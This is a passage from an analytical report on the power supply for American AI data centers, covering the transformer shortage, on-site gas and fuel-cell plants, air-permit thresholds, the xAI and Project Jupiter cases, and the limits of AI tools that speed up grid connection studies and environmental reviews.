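All of this investment together would pay for less than half of a 1 GW on-site power plant, which Holbrook and colleagues estimate would cost $5 billion. A 1 GW data center would bring in $2 billion in about ten weeks, using the lower revenue estimate of $10 billion a year. An AI company could therefore easily finance a whole transformer factory, which is one of the better arguments for expecting money to remove this delay.

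Manufacturers can also raise output substantially by expanding existing factories. Hitachi Energy is spending CA$270 million in Varennes, Quebec, to nearly triple its output of large transformers there. Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million to raise output at its Georgia operation by 70 percent. National supply will rise by a much smaller proportion, because each of these increases applies to only one site.

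Even so, an AI company that offered to fund a transformer factory tomorrow would probably get its first transformers around the end of the decade. The factory would need a building, test equipment and a reliable supply of electrical steel, and its workers would have to learn to wind large transformers. If the expansion already under way ended the shortage in 2028, the company would have paid for a factory just as transformers became easy to buy. The factory might still be a good investment, because delaying a data center by a year is so expensive.

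The United States imports most of its large power transformers, so foreign factories could relieve the shortage sooner than new American ones, but American trade policy makes that harder. The government has imposed tariffs of up to 50 percent on copper, extended steel and aluminum duties to hundreds more products, and raised tariffs on goods from supplier countries such as Brazil, India and China. Federal tax credit rules also discourage developers from using parts linked to China.

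Tariffs on finished transformers encourage companies to build factories in the United States, and several states offer tax breaks to do so, but tariffs on copper and electrical steel raise those factories' costs. The AI companies can easily absorb the higher prices, but a small rural utility that has to replace a failed transformer will find it harder and will have to pass the cost on to its customers.

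### A broker who sees no shortage

Patrick Tarver, who owns the transformer broker Bolt Electrical, told Power Magazine, "There is not a shortage." He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the engineering drawings. He blames utilities, whose approved supplier lists and purchasing rules keep them from considering less familiar manufacturers.

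Tarver adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price for his services, so he has a reason to tell buyers they are looking in the wrong places. His figure also leaves out time spent on drawings. But Wood Mackenzie's average for power transformers is about 29 months, and drawings alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a year. If he can deliver that quickly, some factories have spare capacity that large American buyers aren't using.

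Utilities often have good reasons for their lists. A failed transformer can leave a district without power and take years to replace, and some buyers have to follow rules on testing, cybersecurity or domestic content. AI companies may be freer to experiment on their own sites, and they can afford spare units. If several of them bought from unfamiliar manufacturers and got working transformers in 14 months, utilities would have a strong reason to add those manufacturers to their lists. If delivery times grew to two or three years once orders became large, Tarver's offer would turn out to be a small supply available to a few early buyers.

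Standard designs could save time even at the established factories. A company building ten similar campuses could order the same transformer for all of them, skip most of the engineering after the first, and move a unit from a delayed site to one that was ready. This would be harder for utilities because their older networks use different voltages and their substations have different amounts of space. The factory would still have to wind and test every unit, so standardization would help most where engineering and approvals cause the delay.

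Manufacturers are also buying their suppliers, as GE Vernova is doing with its $9 billion purchase of Trench Group. Trench's products include bushings, the insulated parts that carry electricity through a transformer's metal tank. GE Vernova (2026) says the deal, which should close in late 2027, will increase its capacity for key grid equipment. But the purchase itself creates no new factory, and if GE Vernova kept more of Trench's parts for its own transformers, rival manufacturers would have to find them elsewhere. High margins should attract competitors to Trench's business. Trench expects an adjusted operating margin (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) of about 36 percent in 2028, nearly twice the 18.8 percent that GE Vernova's power business earned in the second quarter of 2026.

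Solid-state transformers may eventually replace some of the smaller transformers. They use power electronics to do part of what steel and copper do in a conventional transformer, and GE Vernova is developing them with large data center companies. In July it expected the first orders as soon as 2027, but by the end of October it had one, for a 6 MW outdoor unit. A 1 GW campus would need more than 160 units of that size, and it would still need conventional transformers to take power from the high-voltage line.

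## Building power on site instead of waiting for the grid

A company that builds its own power plant beside a data center can skip the grid connection study and the wait for new transmission lines. But it needs generators, an air permit, usually a gas pipeline, and enough spare capacity to keep the computers running when a generator fails. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues noted that every major AI cluster outside Elon Musk's companies still ran on grid power. By September 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all arranged to use on-site plants.

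### Four configurations

Developers use terms such as "off-grid" and "microgrid" loosely, sometimes for sites with a grid connection. The connection determines how much help a site can get from the utility.

| Configuration | Normal source of power | What the grid connection allows |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The grid, with on-site generators as backup | Imports |
| Grid-parallel | Both the grid and an on-site plant | Imports, and sometimes exports |
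| Export-only | An on-site plant | Exports but no imports |
| Off-grid | An on-site plant | No connection |

Grid-parallel sites vary in how much they depend on the grid. Suppose a 1,000 MW data center has its own 1,200 MW plant. If the owner also wants the right to import 1,000 MW, the utility has to plan for the whole load, and the plant may save little time. If the owner accepts an import limit of 250 MW, the utility needs to find only a quarter as much capacity. But if the whole plant failed, the data center would have to shed at least 750 MW of load or find another supply.

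An export-only site may never buy power from the grid, but its generators are synchronized with all the others on the network, which helps them handle sudden changes in the data center's demand. An off-grid plant has to absorb those changes on its own.

Some data centers take power from plants that already serve the public, which adds nothing to the total supply. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved this arrangement for a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. If the grid runs short of power, its operator, ERCOT, can order the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes, and the data center must then cut its use or switch to backup power.

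### Bridge power and permanent plants

Bridge power runs a data center until the utility connects it to the grid, after which the generators become backup. xAI used bridge power at Colossus 1, its first large data center in Memphis. It rented 16 MW turbines that fit on ordinary trucks and take only weeks to install, and it added 34 truck-mounted gas engines. Renting let xAI avoid waiting for a factory to build new equipment, and it suits a company that needs its own power for only a year or two.

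A permanent plant has to be reliable for much longer than a temporary one. The American grid is available 99.93 percent of the time on average, or all but about six hours a year. Developers of sites without a grid connection have planned for 99 percent (about 88 hours of outages a year) or 99.9 percent (about 9 hours). Some intend to connect to the grid later and use it as backup.

Even these targets require spare generators. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than five hundred 4.25 MW engines, a little over 2.1 GW in all, for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Some of the extra capacity powers the cooling, and the rest covers breakdowns and maintenance.

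Pandey and colleagues gave these costs and waits in December 2025:

| Equipment | Size of each unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial gas turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | – |
| Reciprocating engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months |

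Small units make it cheaper to keep spares, because one failure takes out only a few megawatts, but they also create more maintenance work. If a plant has 500 engines and each needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, its mechanics must do more than 2,000 services a year, or about six a day.

### Orders and working plants

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for generators. They expect 3 GW of computing capacity to use on-site power by the end of 2026, though elsewhere in the same article they describe the 3 GW as already running. Shackelford County has about 1.5 GW of generators for each gigawatt of computing, and Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans about 1.9. At those ratios, 75 GW of generators would support 40 to 50 GW of computing, or about 13 to 17 times the 3 GW.

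Equipment orders and air permits are both poor guides to how much on-site power will be built. Some buyers have placed binding orders for generating equipment without having a data center site to put it on. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for an air permit to run 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW. The developer may be planning to sign more gas contracts, or it may have requested a large permit in case it finds more gas.

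BloombergNEF forecasts that gas plants at data centers will raise power-sector emissions by 10 percent, or roughly 150 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which allows a rough check on the 75 GW. Project Jupiter's 2.45 GW plant would emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026). The forecast rise is therefore equivalent to the emissions of about 15 such plants, or 35 to 40 GW running constantly. Installed capacity would be larger because of spare units, so the forecast is compatible with 75 GW of orders, but it is also an estimate of plans.

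### When a plant needs a major air permit

Regulators classify a plant by its potential to emit, which is the tons of each pollutant it would release in a year of running at full output. The pollutants that usually matter for gas generators are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog, and carbon monoxide. If a plant could emit 250 tons or more of either in a year, it generally needs a major-source review under the federal Clean Air Act. The developer then has to install the best available pollution controls, model the plant's effect on local air, and usually supply a year of monitoring data. The public gets at least 30 days to comment.

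A plant that could emit 100 tons or more also needs a Title V operating permit, which collects all the plant's obligations in one document. The owner can apply for it up to a year after the plant starts, so the permit needn't delay startup.

A fairly clean 250 MW plant might emit 0.10 grams of NOx for each kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.10 grams = 219 million grams

That is about 241 short tons (of 2,000 pounds), just under the 250-ton limit, which a 259 MW plant would reach. A 1 GW campus would have to cut its emissions rate by about three-quarters to stay below the limit. The threshold is lower in places with polluted air and for combined-cycle plants, which use waste heat to make steam for a second turbine. The table applies the same emissions rate to each threshold.

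| NOx threshold per year | Where it applies | Largest plant below it |
|---|---|---|
| 250 tons | Engines and simple turbines in areas with acceptable air | 259 MW |
| 100 tons | Combined-cycle plants; Northern Virginia and Phoenix | 104 MW |
| 50 tons | Chicago, Salt Lake City and Las Vegas | 52 MW |
| 25 tons | Dallas and Houston | 26 MW |

In the polluted areas, a developer whose plant exceeds the threshold also has to pay other local sources to cut 1.1 to 1.5 tons of emissions for each ton the new plant adds.

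Developers have several ways to avoid the major review. They can accept a legal cap on a plant's hours or fuel, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. If the owner later wants to raise the cap, the regulator reviews the plant as if it were new. Developers can also divide a campus into two plants, though the regulator may decide to count them as one. Or they can buy cleaner equipment. One Texas developer paid a $900 application fee and received a standard permit for 560 MW of fuel cells 26 days after the state received the application.

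### xAI on the Mississippi border

xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, stands a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border. In July 2025, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site on the other side, in Southaven. This moved the air permit out of the hands of Shelby County, Tennessee, which had permitted the turbines at Colossus 1.

The outcome of the federal lawsuit over the Southaven turbines depends on whether Mississippi could treat them as temporary equipment that needed no air permit. The state relied on its own rule for turbines mounted on trailers. The federal exemption for portable engines that stay in one place for less than 12 months doesn't cover turbines of this size, and in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that they must meet a federal emission standard.

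In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. If the plant ran constantly at the emissions rate in the earlier example, it would release nearly 1,160 tons of NOx a year. NOx reacts in sunlight to form ozone, which irritates the lungs and can trigger asthma attacks.

How much pollution the neighbors breathe depends not only on the annual tonnage but also on the wind, the height of the stacks and how well the controls work. A major-source review normally models these effects before a plant starts, but in Southaven the turbines could run before the state had finished that process. Moving across the border was quick, as the permanent plant got its approval about eight months after xAI's affiliate bought the land. A federal ruling against the exemption would make the same shortcut harder for the next company.

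### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is an Oracle campus for OpenAI near Santa Teresa, in southern New Mexico. According to Guzmán (2026), in *How a law to allow microgrids made way*, a state law allowing microgrids made the project possible, and critics say a late amendment let it avoid public regulation. The developer still needed an air permit.

In November 2025, the developer applied to build two gas plants instead of one, each with NOx emissions just below 250 tons a year. The western plant alone would have had 54 turbines. The eastern plant could have emitted 521 tons, so the developer proposed a cap of 248.9. State officials replied that they could not practically enforce limits so close to the 250-ton threshold. When the developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, the state accepted the applications and announced that it intended to approve them.

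The public submitted more than 7,000 comments. News From The States reported that the state's environment secretary agreed to hold a hearing and moved the decision from April 22 to July 21. On April 27, the developer withdrew both applications and filed a new one for fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction without burning it.

The change greatly reduced NOx emissions. A state legal notice, which Nathan Blackwood attached to a comment opposing the permit, gives an estimate of 37.2 tons a year for the whole plant. That works out at about 0.0016 grams per kilowatt-hour, around a sixtieth of the rate in the earlier example. Carbon monoxide, at 161.2 tons, would fall between the 100-ton and 250-ton limits. The fuel cells would still run on pipeline gas and release more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined, according to KANW's *NM Environment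 Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026).

According to the notice, the state intended to issue the permit by August 25, but officials then scheduled a hearing for October 19. At an August meeting about the schedule, the developer's lawyer said the delay would cost the company $325 million a month from November, KANW (2026) reported. The developer wanted an earlier hearing, so its lawyer had a reason to give a high figure.

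By then the project also had no gas. New Energy Economy, a nonprofit that opposes the project, asked the state to dismiss the application for that reason. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Order* (2026) required the parties to respond quickly, but days later the department's *Sua Sponte Order* (2026) withdrew that instruction as premature.

The Green Chile pipeline would run nearly 18 miles and cost about $60 million, according to Construction Owners. If the lawyer's figure is right, six days of delay would cost more than the whole pipeline. But the state refused the proposed route twice, and the opening date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). Federal officials used emergency powers to speed up their review, but Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and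 full output in mid-2028, because FERC has never approved a comparable pipeline as fast as the February date requires.

On August 23, the New Mexico Supreme Court halted Project Jupiter's air permit proceeding and suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization on hold*). The court then refused to let the permit case partly resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On September 17, it unanimously lifted the stay and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The stay lasted less than four weeks, so it explains only a small part of the delay.

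In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reported that construction of the power plant had not begun because the developer was still waiting for the permit. In late October, the New Mexico Environment Department listed only draft permits in its file.

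Gentin (2026) reported on November 5 that the state and the developers of Project Jupiter had jointly asked to postpone its public hearing (*State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). It was the first time the developers had sought a delay. The postponement would have made it very hard for the regulator to meet its November 23 deadline for a decision. Several buildings were up but had no power.

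Jupiter is one of the best examples of a delay that money couldn't remove. The developer changed the technology for the entire plant within months, which solved most of the NOx problem, but it couldn't buy an approved pipeline route. Even so, gas in spring 2027 would come about a year and a half after the first permit application, about a third of the median time from connection request to operation for plants on the grid. The delay doesn't seem to have reduced expectations for the site much. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected that the site would have computing capacity equal to about 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in late 2028.

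### Gas pipelines and skilled workers

A nearby gas pipeline doesn't guarantee fuel for an on-site plant. The developer needs a firm contract for a daily quantity of gas at sufficient pressure, because the pipeline company can cut off customers with interruptible service when the line is full. Gas plants on the grid have the same problem, but when one stops, others can replace it. A data center without a grid connection may need a second pipeline or stored fuel.

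A developer building a pipeline within Texas deals mainly with one state agency. The developer of a site in Sweetwater has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. But a private line of this kind can't use eminent domain, so one unwilling landowner can force the developer to change the route. Lines that need FERC approval take longer. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline for the utility plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus should take 19 months from federal filing to opening.

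Some suppliers deliver compressed gas by truck while a site waits for its pipeline. This can get the first generators running, but a gigawatt plant would use about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day at the rate in the Nexus Hubbard contract.

Construction workers are also scarce. Holbrook and colleagues expect data center builders to be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Building a power plant might account for a fifth to a quarter of the peak workforce on a gigawatt campus, and its effect on the shortage depends on the type of plant. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers to assemble their high-pressure steam equipment. The United States has only about 10,200 boilermakers, and the government expects that number to fall. Engine plants don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, who are already the largest trade on data center sites.

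Fuel cells don't require most of these scarce trades, which is part of their appeal. Developers can also cut the hours that licensed electricians spend on site by about 85 percent by assembling mechanical and electrical systems in factories. So the labor shortage looks easier to address with money and better design than a dispute over a pipeline route, although training a boilermaker or an electrician takes years.

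### Running without the grid

AI training makes an isolated power plant hard to run. Thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's demand rises and falls sharply. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these can twist a turbine's shaft back and forth until it wears out. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth them.

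Low demand can also raise emissions. Modern gas turbines burn cleanly only above roughly half of their maximum output, or about 35 percent with upgrades. If a training run stops and the load falls below that level, the controls change how the fuel burns, and emissions of NOx and carbon monoxide jump. The developer has to account for these emissions in the permit application, so a plant that is clean at full output could still have trouble staying under its annual limit.

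A normal grid connection also provides inertia and fault current. Inertia comes from the heavy spinning parts of the generators on the network, which resist sudden changes in speed. Fault current is the surge that generators send into a short circuit, which circuit breakers use to detect and disconnect the fault. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a fault. Fuel cells, batteries and solar panels connect through electronics that limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, which may be too little to trip an ordinary breaker. Owners can fix this with special protection equipment or with synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that supply inertia and fault current without burning fuel.

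Fuel cells also respond too slowly to follow an AI load by themselves. Bloom Energy, which makes Jupiter's fuel cells, pairs them with supercapacitors, devices that store a little energy and release it quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing example they cite has 58 MW. The redesign therefore added engineering risk, although it made the permit easier to get.

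Solar panels and batteries would avoid the air permit and the pipeline. Crusoe, a data center developer, and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small site this way in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It has 12 MW of solar panels, batteries made from used electric car packs, and the grid as backup. Over seven months it was available 99.2 percent of the time, a rate of about 70 hours of outages a year. That's good for a first attempt, but a gigawatt site would need far more land and storage, and without the grid it would also have to keep running through long cloudy spells.

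### Whether the bottleneck moves

On-site power replaces the wait for a grid connection with other delays, which are much shorter in friendly states. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered 2.3 GW of on-site generation in Texas. OpenAI's Shackelford County campus was about to start operating in September 2026. If the order was for that campus, as the order's size suggests, the first power would have come about a year after it was placed. A utility in a crowded region might not finish its connection study in that time.

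On-site power also adds to supply, because many of the generators come from manufacturers that utilities buy from much less. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders rose from 12 to 22 in about a year. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines for the Shackelford County site, plans to grow from 3.5 GW a year to about 10 GW by 2030.

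Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site capacity to at least double every year for several years. If it doubled annually from 3 GW at the end of 2026, it would reach 48 GW at the end of 2030, close to the 50 GW projected for all American AI data centers. That would require most or all of the generators now on order, installed at sites with gas and permits. The forecast leaves little room for projects like Jupiter, so the actual total will probably be lower, though even half of the 48 GW would be a large contribution.

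The sites where plants can be built fastest may also run out. A county with clean air and a nearby pipeline can approve the first few plants easily, but each one uses some of the pipeline's capacity and adds ozone-forming NOx. If the area's ozone then rises above the federal standard, the threshold for major review drops from 250 tons a year to 100 or less, and the next developer has to pay other polluters nearby to cut their emissions. Later plants there would then take longer to build.

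## What AI can speed up in studies, permits and factories

AI and older kinds of automation can do some of the work needed for a new power supply much faster than people can, but the opening date also depends on steps other than paperwork and calculation. MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, used to need more than two years for the first phase of a large connection study. With new software, it recently finished one in about 90 days, but its schedules for whole studies kept slipping.

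### What fills the time

| What fills the time | Examples | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and drafting | Grid models, environmental statements, transformer drawings | Most of it, though people still have to check the results |
| Waiting for a decision | An application on a busy official's desk | Waits due to short staffing, but not deliberate delay |
| Legally fixed periods | Public comment, time allowed for lawsuits | Nothing, unless someone changes the law or rule |
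| Negotiation | Land leases, cost sharing, power contracts | Preparation, and perhaps the search for a deal |
| Physical work | Wildlife surveys, blade casting, line construction | A little through better planning, more with capable robots |

A single step can contain several of these. In principle, a connection study is mostly calculation, but it also includes weeks in which developers correct their data and the companies that own the lines review the proposed upgrades.

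Once a developer has signed a connection agreement, calculation accounts for very little of the remaining wait. MISO has attributed about 40 percent of delays at this stage to transmission owners, 18 percent to regulation, 11 percent to problems with power contracts, and 8 percent each to supply chains and economics, according to Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026), in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*. Some of the contract problems arose because slow studies left prices out of date and developers had to renegotiate them. Faster studies would prevent some of those problems, but they wouldn't speed up the construction of substations.

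### Amdahl's law

Suppose a power plant takes five years from application to operation, and connection studies take two of those years. If AI cuts the time for studies by 90 percent, they take 0.2 years. The other steps still take three years, so the plant opens after 3.2 years, 36 percent sooner. Even if the studies took no time, the plant would still need three years.

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up a program less than people hoped, because some of its steps had to run one after another. If p is the share of the time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes:

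new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

The table applies the formula to a five-year wait.

| Share of the wait that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4.5 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| 40 percent | 4 years | 3.2 years | 3 years |
| 80 percent | 3 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |

Doubling the speed of 80 percent of the process saves as much time as eliminating 40 percent of it. A modest tool that helped with permits, contracts and construction could therefore save a developer more time than a much more advanced one that only ran grid models.

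The example is fairly realistic. American plants completed in 2024 took a median of 35 months to go from signing a connection agreement to starting operation, so even with instant studies, a typical plant would still have waited about three years.

The formula overstates the saving when another long step, such as the wait for a turbine, runs at the same time. It can understate the saving when projects queue for the same engineer, because finishing one study sooner shortens the wait for all the projects behind it. To account for this, p has to include the time projects spend waiting for the engineer.

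### Automated connection studies

Grid operators, software companies and journalists have published many impressive figures for faster studies. Only some come from live use.

| Tool and task | Reported change | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SUGAR at MISO, first phase of the 2021 study | Over 600 days to 10 | Rerun of a finished study |
| SUGAR at MISO, first phase of the 2023 study | About 90 days, against over two years for earlier studies | Live use |
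| SUGAR at SPP, building the grid model | 12 weeks to 2 | Live use |
| SPP's online application system | 10 hours to 5 per application | Live use |
| Hitachi's AI at SPP, one process | Nearly three weeks to under an hour | Vendor's claim |
| Hitachi's AI at SPP, study analysis | 80 percent less time | Target |
| Google's HyperQ at PJM, checking applications | Weeks to minutes | Vendor's claim |

SUGAR, software that the energy data firm Enverus now sells, builds the model of the grid, finds overloaded equipment, chooses upgrades and divides their cost among developers. Its methods come more from computer chip simulation than from chatbots. It chooses upgrades by rules that the grid operator MISO has published, so developers can in principle check those choices.

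MISO first tried SUGAR on a study that its engineers had already completed by hand. The software took 10 days and reached largely similar results, according to a letter from FERC commissioner David Rosner to the grid operators, quoted in pv magazine's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). The results matched the earlier analysis 99.2 percent of the time, according to a Q&A that ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers, published after a webinar. In a study that found 1,000 overloads, a 0.8 percent mismatch would affect eight of them, and one wrongly chosen transmission line could add tens of millions of dollars to someone's bill.

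The 10 days and the 600 days aren't fully comparable. The 600 days run from the official start of the first phase to its final results, so they include every pause for missing data and outside review, while a rerun of a finished study has few such pauses. The 90 days that MISO needed for its 2023 cluster are a better guide to what SUGAR can do in practice, and are still a very large improvement. But that cluster was easier to study because it had 351 requests, fewer than half the 778 in the cluster before it.

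MISO's rules allow about 100 days for the first phase, 105 for the second, 60 for the third and 108 for negotiating the agreement, according to *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025). SUGAR's 90 days for the first phase is therefore only 10 days shorter than the rules allow. In practice, however, the full process has taken three to four years instead of the 373 days in the rules. Compared with the 2021 study, which took 600 days, SUGAR saves about 510 days, or 40 percent of a process that lasts three and a half years.

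At the time of the webinar, MISO had no plans to use SUGAR in the second and third phases. These include stability studies, which test whether generators stay synchronized after a fault, and studies of neighboring grids. MISO hoped a quick first phase would leave more time for the later phases within the one-year limit.

So far the whole process hasn't become reliably faster. Campbell and colleagues found that MISO postponed its 2022, 2023 and 2025 clusters in January 2026 and again every month until June. Westphal, a manager at MISO, blames developers who withdrew late from the 2019 to 2021 clusters, which forced restudies and delayed the projects behind them. Adopting the software also took time. RTO Insider's *2023 Queue Cycle Delayed into 2025 as MISO Seeks Software Help* reported that MISO held back a 123 GW cluster while it evaluated whether the SUGAR software could help. S&P Global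 reports that MISO aims for a one-year process by the 2028 cluster.

Developers have complained about the quality of the quick results. They must decide after the first phase whether to stay in the queue, and leaving later costs them more. If the software chooses an upgrade that the line's owner then rejects, a developer may have committed money based on the wrong cost estimate. Campbell and colleagues report that some customers expect engineers to spend the time saved in the first phase correcting mistakes in later ones. MISO lets developers propose alternatives to the upgrades, and developers may trust the results more once one cluster has gone through the entire process.

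Automation could eventually do more than its record at MISO suggests. If a restudy took 10 days, a late withdrawal would be much less disruptive. Developers would also be less likely to lose a customer or a tax credit while waiting for a study, so fewer should withdraw. And if they could run a reliable version of the study themselves before applying, they wouldn't need to enter the queue to find out what a connection would cost.

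### SPP and PJM

Even a large time saving on one task can be a small share of the total time needed to evaluate a new plant. At SPP, MISO's western neighbor, that evaluation took 27.5 months on average, according to Hitachi's *Is the U.S. Power Grid on the Brink*. Cutting model building by 10 weeks saves about 8 percent of that. The process that Hitachi cut from nearly three weeks to under an hour accounts for about 2.5 percent, although engineers may repeat it several times in a study.

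The project's 80 percent target, reported by POWER Magazine, covers only the time spent on analysis. If it applied to the entire evaluation, it would reduce the average from 27.5 months to 5.5. SPP's current cluster, its largest ever, began in December 2025 and should produce agreements in May 2027, about 17 months later. If SPP keeps to that schedule, the evaluation will take over a third less time than the average. Hitachi's software would not be the only reason, because SPP's vice president of engineering, Casey Cathey, says other measures have also greatly reduced evaluation times. SPP also temporarily stopped accepting new clusters to clear its backlog.

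A rule change may save SPP more time than any software. Under a plan that FERC accepted in March 2026, SPP will design its main transmission lines in advance and charge developers a fixed fee per megawatt to use them. Engineers will then need to study only the local equipment. SPP expects 180 days from the close of applications to a signed agreement, compared with at least 12 months under its old process. This is also a target, and too high a fee could drive developers away. But a developer who knows the main cost before applying has much less reason to withdraw after the study, and withdrawals caused most of the restudies.

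PJM is using AI earlier in the process, to check applications. Some run to 6,000 pages, and engineers have had to confirm that each developer controls its land, has financing and has signed in ink where the rules require it. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* says that HyperQ, developed by Alphabet's Tapestry project, can do in minutes what normally takes weeks. Google, which Alphabet also owns, paid for the article.

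PJM closed its first application window under the new rules on April 27, 2026, with 811 proposals. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) announced on August 3 that 715 had qualified. HyperQ may well have sped up the screening, but even at minutes per application, the results took fourteen weeks. PJM says it will evaluate the tool's effect during this cycle, which should end in 2028. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy are having success with AI in parts of the connection process.

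In the same announcement, PJM said that developers held signed agreements for another 51 GW, and that many of these projects were not being built or were waiting for state permits and equipment. No improvement in study software would help these projects.

According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI to speed up connection studies and help run the grid. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning.

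### Tools for environmental review

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a federal research center, has built a set of AI tools for NEPA reviews. They draw on more than 140,000 past review documents. PNNL's *PermitAI* gives three very different savings for three kinds of work:

- **Research:** about 50 percent, from testers' experience of searching and questioning old reviews
- **Sorting public comments:** 94 percent on average, across more than ten real cases from four agencies
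- **Drafting:** up to about 15 percent for a section of an environmental impact statement

PNNL developed the tools and is looking for partners to fund them, so it has a reason to present them favorably. The pattern is still believable, because sorting comments is repetitive and easy to check, while a section on groundwater has to be right.

The drafting test is the most carefully described. In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues had AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write 102 sections of published statements, with detailed instructions and an average of six source documents per section. Three AI models then scored the drafts from 1 to 5, using checklists that specialists had written. Anthropic's agent had the highest average score, 3.75. Its accuracy score was 3.47, between partly correct and mostly correct.

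Human specialists gave the same agent 4.1 for its drafts on 25 of the tasks. For each task, they saw only the attempt that the AI models had judged the best of five, so this score somewhat overstates the agent's usual performance. The agents in the test ran on 2025 models, and all three companies have since released better ones.

The agents took roughly 8 to 14 minutes per section on average. The 19 specialists who took part estimated that such agents could save one to five hours per subsection, according to OpenAI (2026), which helped design the test. If five hours is 15 percent of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours, and 28 of them remain even with an agent's help. Most of that time probably goes to gathering data, checking facts and revising. The specialists' estimate may already be too low for newer models, especially if these can check their own sources.

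A 15 percent saving on drafting would shorten a whole review only slightly. If drafting took a quarter of the 3.5 years that the median statement needed in the 2010s, the saving would be less than seven weeks. OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall eventually from months to weeks. That would require much more than faster writing, because the comment period for a major air permit alone lasts 30 days.

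Local governments have automated some simpler permits. SolarAPP+, developed by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, checks rooftop solar designs against building codes and can issue a permit immediately. After the January 2025 fires, California gave Los Angeles an AI tool that checks rebuilding plans before property owners submit them. These tools work well where the rules are specific enough for software to apply, which is not the case when a county board decides whether a gas plant fits the character of the area.

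Texas could approve a fuel-cell plant in 26 days because the state had already set out its requirements in a standard permit. If more governments wrote standard permits, AI could check applications against them in minutes. Legislators would first have to give up the right to decide each case separately, which their constituents might oppose.

### More applications and more objections

Faster tools also make it easier to apply for grid connection. In a statement published by Enverus (2026), which sells the software, a vice president at the solar developer Inovateus Solar said that finding and checking promising areas used to take six months to a year and now takes hours. If other developers can do the same, grid operators may receive many more requests. If an operator completes twice as many studies but also receives twice as many applications, the wait stays the same.

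Requiring deposits and land rights is a fairly good defense against a flood of AI-written applications, because AI can't supply either. When MISO introduced automatic penalties for withdrawing, about half of the requests in its 2023 cluster left before the first phase began, and MISO credits the penalties. It has also capped the size of each cluster. Developers filled the 2025 cluster to its overall limit of about 78 GW, and another 31 GW was left for the next one. The cap depends on peak demand in the region, so faster software doesn't raise it.

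People can comment on a project without paying a deposit. In Britain, a service called Objector already sells AI-written objections to planning applications. US agencies must respond to significant points that the public raises about an environmental review, and AI can produce many points. PNNL reports that its software sorts 2,500 comments an hour. At that speed, it could have sorted the 7,000 comments on the first permit applications for Oracle's Project Jupiter in less than three hours, but New Mexico's officials would still have had to decide whether to approve 54 gas turbines beside a small town.

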